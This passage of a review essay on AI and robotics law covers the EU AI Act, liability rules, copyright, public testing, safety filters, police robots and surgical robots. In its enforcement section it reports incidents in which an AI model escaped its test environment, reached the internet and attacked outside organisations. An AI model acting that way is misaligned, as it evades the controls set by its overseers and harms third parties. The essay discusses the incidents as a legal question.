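A model with "systemic risk" brings further duties, including safety evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes two ways to identify one. The first is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is the amount of computation used in training, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies above 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training,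 and then by six. For GPT-3:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply to the model that Boine and Rolnick used to criticise the 2021 draft. Providers of models above the threshold can argue that their model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it or change it.

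This number is as arbitrary as the user threshold in Warren and Graham's bill. Carey mainly objects that the Act leaves the meaning of systemic risk uncertain and lets companies decide much of it. He also sees a gap between models and systems, because a system could spread the risk without belonging to any high-risk category.

The Act now settles who is responsible for the employer's chatbot, because anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This is close to the Council's 2021 solution, which Boine and Rolnick thought users could not manage. The original provider must help with documentation, but it can still avoid this work by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, as they predicted.

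The final Act addresses only some of their other criticisms. Its rules for models drop the predictability requirement. Providers still assess their own risks, though the Commission can now evaluate models itself. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and EU whistleblower protection covers people who report one. The Act does not require companies to disclose hand patches or the AI Office to publish incident reports.

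### The first enforcement dispute

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The first test concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident disclosed by Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information.

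Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The EU AI Act may not give regulators the power to punish the companies over the lab incidents, because it exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also disputed the law's reach. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

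The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which helps the companies. The other side can point out that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might seem to include an agent loose on the internet. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and no one intended the agent to break into another company.

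The Commission has a better argument based on the duties for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess risks that may come from development as well as from sale and use. This argument looks strong if the model was already on the market and weaker if not.

### Would victims get compensation?

Fines do not compensate the people an AI system harms. In Europe, a claimant usually has to prove damage, somebody's fault and a causal link between the two. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, explained that this is hard with AI because victims cannot see how a system reached its output, and many companies may have contributed to it. Often a person also supervises the system, and courts tend to blame that person even if they had little real control.

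The Commission proposed two directives in 2022. One revised the Product Liability Directive, under which manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and extended it to software. The other, the AI Liability Directive, still required fault but made it easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could sometimes presume causation. The Mozilla Foundation welcomed the second proposal because it covered discrimination and invasions of privacy, while the first covered only material harm.

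An employer's chatbot might rank an applicant low because of her ethnic origin. If the chatbot is not legally high-risk, a court cannot use the AI Liability Directive to order disclosure of evidence about it. Botero Arcila thought this denied an effective remedy to victims of systems that were just as opaque but not on the high-risk list.

The applicant would face another obstacle if a recruiter looked at the ranking before rejecting her. A recital, or explanatory clause, said the directive need not apply when AI only advised a person who then acted. Because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, this could exclude many of the decisions that most affect people's rights. The applicant might have to show how far the recruiter relied on the ranking before she could get the evidence she needed to show it. Companies would also have a reason to put people in nominal control of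 decisions. But recitals are not binding on their own, and courts might have read this one narrowly.

Even a proven violation might not count as damage. The Austrian postal service used an algorithm to infer people's political sympathies, and a man who was offended by the party it assigned to him asked for €1,000. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in his case that claimants must prove damage as well as a breach of data-protection law to get compensation. National courts have awarded small sums for distress. In 2014 a Barcelona court gave €8,000 to a man who had claimed more than €2 million from Google.

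Botero Arcila recommended removing the exclusion for AI advice and allowing disclosure orders for any opaque system. She also suggested similar evidence rules for discrimination and other rights claims, where a court can order a company to stop the conduct even if it caused no damage to compensate. She had not yet worked out her position on generative AI, and that section of the draft was a bracketed note that began "Still thinking about this".

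The journal version, Botero Arcila's *AI liability in Europe*, came out in September 2024 with a new subtitle about risk regulation and human oversight. The Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive at the centre of her argument, as Chambers' *The EU's approach to AI liability* reports.

The revised Product Liability Directive did pass, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will help people injured by defective software, but it does not count discrimination alone as damage. The rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, which shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once she presents facts that suggest discrimination. She would have to find those facts without the disclosure rules that the Commission abandoned.

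### Copyright and pre-training

Purpose causes a similar problem in copyright law. In their poster, *Break It Till You Make It*, Yew and Hadfield-Menell worried that proposed tests for liability depend on a model's eventual purpose, which may not exist yet when developers copy works for pre-training, the general training done before anyone adapts the model for a product.

In the United States, the fair use defence depends partly on why someone copied a work and how the copying affects the market for it. If a company copies novels to train a product that writes competing novels, a court can weigh the purpose and the market effect together. But one company might pre-train a general model and another might adapt it to write novels. The first company would have copied the books without that product in mind, and the second may have copied nothing. To hold the first company responsible for the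 second's infringement, a court would usually need evidence that the first company knew about the infringement, encouraged it or could control it.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California, ruling on the facts before them, accepted fair use defences from Anthropic and Meta for training AI, though not for Anthropic's library of pirated books. Four months earlier, another federal judge had rejected the defence for Ross Intelligence. Ross had used a competitor's material to train its legal search tool, so its purpose was clearly commercial from the start.

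## How should robots be developed, tested and used?

Most robots, unlike general-purpose AI models, have a fixed use they can be tested for, but they can injure people who never chose to use them, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The remaining five Boston papers dealt with how teams should build robots, how companies should test them, and how police and surgeons should use them.

### Building equity into development

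Robots with facial recognition have failed to identify Black women as human, and others have labelled Black men as criminals because of their appearance. In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2023) partly blame a "culture of modularity", in which people who build one part of a system see the whole system's harms as somebody else's responsibility. For example, a camera engineer might expect the team that programs the robot's behaviour to prevent discrimination, and that team might expect the customer to do it.

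Their answer is to change how teams work. Agile development proceeds in short, repeated cycles instead of following one long plan. In Scrum, the common form that they adapted, a team chooses tasks for a cycle of up to a month, builds something, shows it to the people who will use it, and discusses how to work better next time. Equity enters this routine in three steps:

- The team investigates established methods for finding and preventing unfairness, and chooses those that suit the project.
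- It learns the methods and makes them part of its ordinary work.
- It checks the results, makes improvements and repeats the process.

A team building a delivery robot might interview disabled residents and test whether the robot detects wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians. It would treat a failed test like any other serious bug, and after launch it would watch for unexpected incidents. The steps also apply to the team's own culture and skills. If no member knows how to run the interviews, the team has to find someone who does.

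The reasoning resembles Froomkin's case for dealing with problems early. But the method relies on the people whose habits it is meant to change. A team with a deadline can choose the easiest tests, and seldom has the power to cancel a product whose purpose is unfair. Hundt and colleagues released a later version of the paper in February 2024.

### Testing on the public

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, argued that companies roughly release some robots and AI systems widely and test their safety afterwards. Regulators did not let companies do this with vaccines, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Millar and Heppner call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing. Engineers often reserve the term for systems whose failure could be disastrous. The broader definition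 also covers products that harm people even when they work as intended, so it includes social media algorithms as well as self-driving cars.

Their clearest case is from 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision detection and emergency braking, but Uber had switched these off for the test. Uber's software failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver did not brake in time. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

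Tesla's customers test many of its automated driving features, which the company has for years labelled "beta", the software industry's word for a version still under test. Millar and Heppner cite 736 crashes and 17 deaths involving these features since 2019. Those figures show a real risk, but comparing it with the risk of ordinary driving would require the number of miles driven.

They borrow three principles from medical research:

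- **Informed consent:** Developers would tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.
- **Standard of care:** Developers would not take away the best existing protection in order to try a new one.
- **Adverse event reporting:** Developers would report harms, as drug companies must. They could stop a test when harms passed an agreed threshold, and publish the data so that people knew the risks.

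The first principle would change experiments like Facebook's "emotional contagion" study. Researchers altered the mix of positive and negative posts shown to 689,003 users to find out whether moods spread. They said users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, but Millar and Heppner think such agreements are not enough.

The second principle would have applied directly to Uber, which said it had disabled Volvo's system to reduce the potential for erratic driving. Two systems that can both brake may well interfere with each other. But medical ethics allows a new treatment to replace an established one only if the evidence suggests that it will be at least as good, so Uber would have needed such evidence about its own system before disabling Volvo's.

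Events in San Francisco illustrated the need for the third. In August 2023 Waymo and Cruise won permission to run as many driverless taxis there as they wanted. That year, firefighters filed more than 75 reports of autonomous vehicles interfering with their work, according to a city official on *Crash Test Dummies*, an episode of the podcast IRL. On 2 October, two days after the Boston conference, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month.

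Millar and Heppner did not say whether their principles should be law, technical standards or voluntary good practice. The Cruise case is an argument for making them law, because a company has a reason to leave out the worst part when it describes an accident.

### Must every pedestrian consent?

Someone at the conference described a street on which every pedestrian had to consent to every passing experimental Tesla. Grossman, who reported this in net.wars, thought that asking for consent would neither benefit pedestrians nor make the cars safer. She wanted companies to stop using pedestrians on public roads as "unwitting crash test dummies".

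Grossman attributes the consent proposal to Strawn and Sokol, but it is in Millar and Heppner's draft. The two papers were in the same session, which may explain the confusion. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots as Tools for Precise and Assistive AI Regulation* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) comes closest by suggesting that robots could show nearby pedestrians how certain their predictions are, and that passengers who saw a car's reasoning could decide whether to keep using it. The draft does not propose asking pedestrians for consent, though Strawn or Sokol may have supported the idea during the discussion.

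The objection exposes a gap in Millar and Heppner's argument. They count pedestrians and cyclists as test subjects but do not explain how someone crossing the road could opt out. If the car had to stop whenever one person refused, it could not be tested on a busy street.

American medical rules allow some emergency trials on patients who cannot consent, provided that researchers consult the community and publicise the trial beforehand, among other conditions. Cities could do something similar with robots. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, argue that local officials can use existing policies to meet public demands for consultation, clear rules on robots' behaviour and the release of safety data. Consultation is weaker than consent because it gives nobody a veto. A company can meet the other two demands without pedestrians' consent, for example by leaving the emergency brakes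 on and reporting crashes.

### What a safety filter can guarantee

Strawn and Sokol wanted regulators to study particular engineering techniques instead of writing rules for AI in general. Their example was a safety filter that Strawn had developed with two other engineers. It works alongside a controller, a program trained by trial and error to steer a robot to its destination. The filter predicts where pedestrians will be over the next few moments, allows for errors in those predictions, and changes the controller's planned path only as much as needed to keep the robot clear of people.

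The allowance for error comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose engineers want to predict a pedestrian's position at five future moments, with at most a 5% chance of an excessive error at any of them. They divide the 5% equally, which leaves 1% for each moment. They then test the predictor on 999 recorded walks that it did not see in training, and sort its errors at each moment from smallest to largest. The rank of the error to use is:

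(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990

If a new pedestrian behaves like those in the recordings, the new error is equally likely to fall at any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th. If the 990th error is 0.6 metres at one moment, and the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from people, the filter keeps the robot 0.9 metres from the predicted position. Even if the pedestrian is 0.6 metres closer than predicted, the gap is still 0.3 metres.

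The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The pedestrians on the street behave like those in the recordings.
- The robot does not itself change how they move, for example by making them jump aside.
- The filter finds a path that keeps the required distance. In practice it is a neural network that solves the problem only approximately, and in a dense crowd there may be no such path.

Strawn and Sokol accept that the guarantee no longer holds if the assumptions fail, though small departures from the recorded behaviour weaken it only slightly. The calculation also assumes that the observed positions of pedestrians are correct, but Smart and Grimm told the 2018 conference that robots' sensors are "late, noisy, and wrong".

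Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee only limits the average risk across encounters. If that limit is 1%, a robot that meets 500 people a day could come too close to five of them. If 2% of those people use wheelchairs, the robot could come too close to half of the wheelchair users and nobody else, and still meet the limit. Strawn and Sokol recognise that predictions can be much worse for people who move differently from those in the data, and recommend checking datasets for bias. A regulator could also require a separate limit for each group.

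In simulations with a 1% risk limit, the filter caused fewer collisions than the original controller and reached the destination more often than a very cautious alternative. The authors acknowledge that the simulations were too simple to certify a self-driving car.

They suggest that an agency could set the acceptable risk, make companies disclose their assumptions and test predictors on standard recordings, much like a driving test. Investigators could also examine the logged predictions after a crash. Because the filter is a separate module, an agency could inspect it without seeing the rest of a company's design. This is a benefit of the modularity that Hundt and colleagues criticise. The risk is that people could take a certificate for one part as covering the whole robot, when a robot with a good predictor could still have faulty brakes.

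### Rules for police robots

*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) covers autonomous and remote-controlled machines, including bomb-disposal robots, drones, four-legged "robot dogs" and wheeled patrol robots. Police use them to respond to calls, enforce laws, patrol and, rarely, apply force. In 2016, police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from Chula Vista, California, where police send drones to emergency calls. The drones reach the most serious incidents in an average of 3.9 minutes, compared with 6.3 for officers on the ground. A drone can do little more than watch, but that can be valuable. One operator saw that a man reported for waving a gun was holding a lighter, and told the officers on their way. In almost a quarter of cases, nobody had to go to the scene.

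Evidence for patrol robots is much weaker. Their manufacturer, Knightscope, credited its K5 robot with a 46% fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, also in California. The city's police chief acknowledged that the robot had led to few arrests.

The paper identifies seven groups of risks: loss of privacy, more use of force, excessive enforcement of minor laws, unequal treatment, malfunctions and hacking, the effect of a robot's appearance, and police forces without the skill to use robots responsibly. Appearance matters because a robot dog may remind Black Americans of the police dogs used against civil rights protesters.

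It is hard to predict how remotely operated robots would affect police use of force. An officer at a safe distance has less reason to shoot out of fear and more time to negotiate, but may also find it easier to hurt someone seen on a screen. Isaacs and colleagues say this needs more study.

They also consider simply applying the existing rules for officers to robots. This works for rules that restrain police, because an unjustified search does the same harm when a robot carries it out. It often fails for rules that give police extra powers. Officers may pat down a suspect whom they have stopped if they fear a weapon, for example, but a robot's operator is in no danger. The authors therefore propose additional rules:

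- Elected lawmakers should approve each type of robot and its uses, and police should seek new approval when the technology changes.
- Police should publish data on where they use robots and whether they work.
- Once a drone has shown that there is no immediate threat, calls about drugs or mental health should go to other services.
- Police should need a warrant to track someone over time with robot data, or to send a robot into a home without consent.
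- Lethal autonomous weapons should be off limits. If lawmakers allow any armed robots, a supervisor should have to approve each use of force.
- Lawmakers should decide which laws robots may enforce perfectly and where some leeway is better.
- Manufacturers should vet their police customers and be able to disable robots that police misuse.

Under the first rule, every new model could require another political debate, and the authors admit that approval at both state and local level might be too much. California has a similar law, which requires police to get approval before they acquire military-grade equipment. In May 2023, after months of debate, Los Angeles accepted a donated robot dog worth nearly $280,000, according to the magazine Undark. New York's police bought theirs with seized assets, without the council's authorisation.

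Legislatures have done less about weapons since the conference. A Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots did not pass in the 2023–2024 session, the magazine Governing reports. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that police sometimes need remote-controlled robots for "less-lethal force". A later New York bill would also prohibit unarmed police robots that could cause injury. Isaacs's team now supports a moratorium, rather than a permanent ban, on the use of force by robots.

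Police have continued to use robots to keep officers out of danger. In March 2024 a gunman in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a remote-controlled police robot dog three times, according to GBH's *How AI-powered robots in law enforcement could become a tool for supercharging police bias* (2024). New York's police tried a K5 in the Times Square subway station but ended the trial after a few months.

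Isaacs and Friedman's organisation, the Policing Project at New York University, has turned many of the draft's ideas into model rules. Its *Accountability* adds that human operators should decide where a robot patrols and identify themselves when they speak through it, and that their commands should be recorded automatically.

### Who is liable when a surgical robot errs?

A surgical patient can consent to a robot beforehand, unlike a pedestrian or a police suspect. That does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. Vuletić, a criminal lawyer, and Koprivčić, a surgeon, took up this question in *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment Performed by an Autonomous Robot-surgeon* (2023). They use four levels of autonomy:

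| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The surgeon makes every movement through the robot | da Vinci |
| Shared control | The robot corrects the surgeon's movements, for instance by removing tremor | Steady Hand |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot carries out tasks while the surgeon watches and can intervene | CyberKnife |
| Full autonomy | The robot plans and performs the operation | None in ordinary use |

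Robots in ordinary hospital use in 2026 still depend on surgeons. Surgeons had used da Vinci robots in 10 million operations by the end of 2021, according to Counsel's *Robotics*. The engineers who built STAR, a robot that stitched pigs' intestines, described that work as supervised, although Vuletić and Koprivčić give STAR as an example of full autonomy. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University went further, clipping and cutting the ducts and arteries of eight gallbladders without a surgeon's control, but this was one stage of an operation and the gallbladders came from dead pigs.

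Suppose a robot removing a patient's gallbladder mistakenly cuts the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct, which leads to the gallbladder. The patient then needs major surgery to repair the damage.

In countries such as Croatia, prosecutors must show that a doctor broke professional standards and that this caused foreseeable harm. A surgeon who makes a harmful cut using a da Vinci surgical robot is in the same position as one using a scalpel. If the robot was acting autonomously under a surgeon's supervision, the court would ask whether a careful surgeon would have noticed the mistake and stopped the robot. Vuletić and Koprivčić think existing law can deal with both situations, although greater autonomy gives the surgeon a better defence. A fully autonomous robot would make the cut without a surgeon choosing or supervising it.

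The hospital could be responsible if it ignored the instructions or neglected maintenance, perhaps by leaving a camera out of alignment. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so prosecutors there would have to identify the employee at fault.

The manufacturer's engineers could be criminally negligent if they knew that the robot confused the ducts in inflamed tissue and sold it anyway. If the robot had passed every required test, they would argue that they had taken proper care and could not have predicted what it would learn to do. In that case, perhaps nobody would be criminally liable.

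Vuletić and Koprivčić also argue that professional standards would stop being a useful test, because programmers would build those standards into the robot and it would rarely break them. This is less convincing, because a robot can contain the rule "identify the duct before cutting" and still identify the wrong duct. It also conflicts with their point about manufacturers, which assumes that the robot learns and behaves in ways its makers cannot control.

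The paper concludes that surgeons should always keep the final decision. Its most vivid example is from the war in Croatia in 1991 and 1992, when surgeons treated a man with a gunshot wound to the carotid artery in his neck. The standard procedure was to reconstruct the artery, but the surgeons tied it off, despite the risk of a fatal stroke, because other badly injured people were waiting. The man survived without complications. The case shows that a good surgeon may need to break the rules, but one success does not show how often such decisions turn out well, or that no future machine could make them.

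They recommend closing the gap in criminal law with new offences that apply before a patient is harmed. A manufacturer could then be prosecuted for releasing a poorly tested robot, but a careful one would still escape prosecution. That may be acceptable, since criminal law does not normally punish people for accidents they could not foresee, though compensation is the more practical problem for the patient.

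Civil law can hold a company liable without finding it at fault. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* recommends strict liability for manufacturers and sellers when a robot replaces a doctor entirely. If such a robot severed a patient's bile duct, she would not have to prove that an engineer had been careless, but under ordinary product liability law she would still have to show that the robot was defective.
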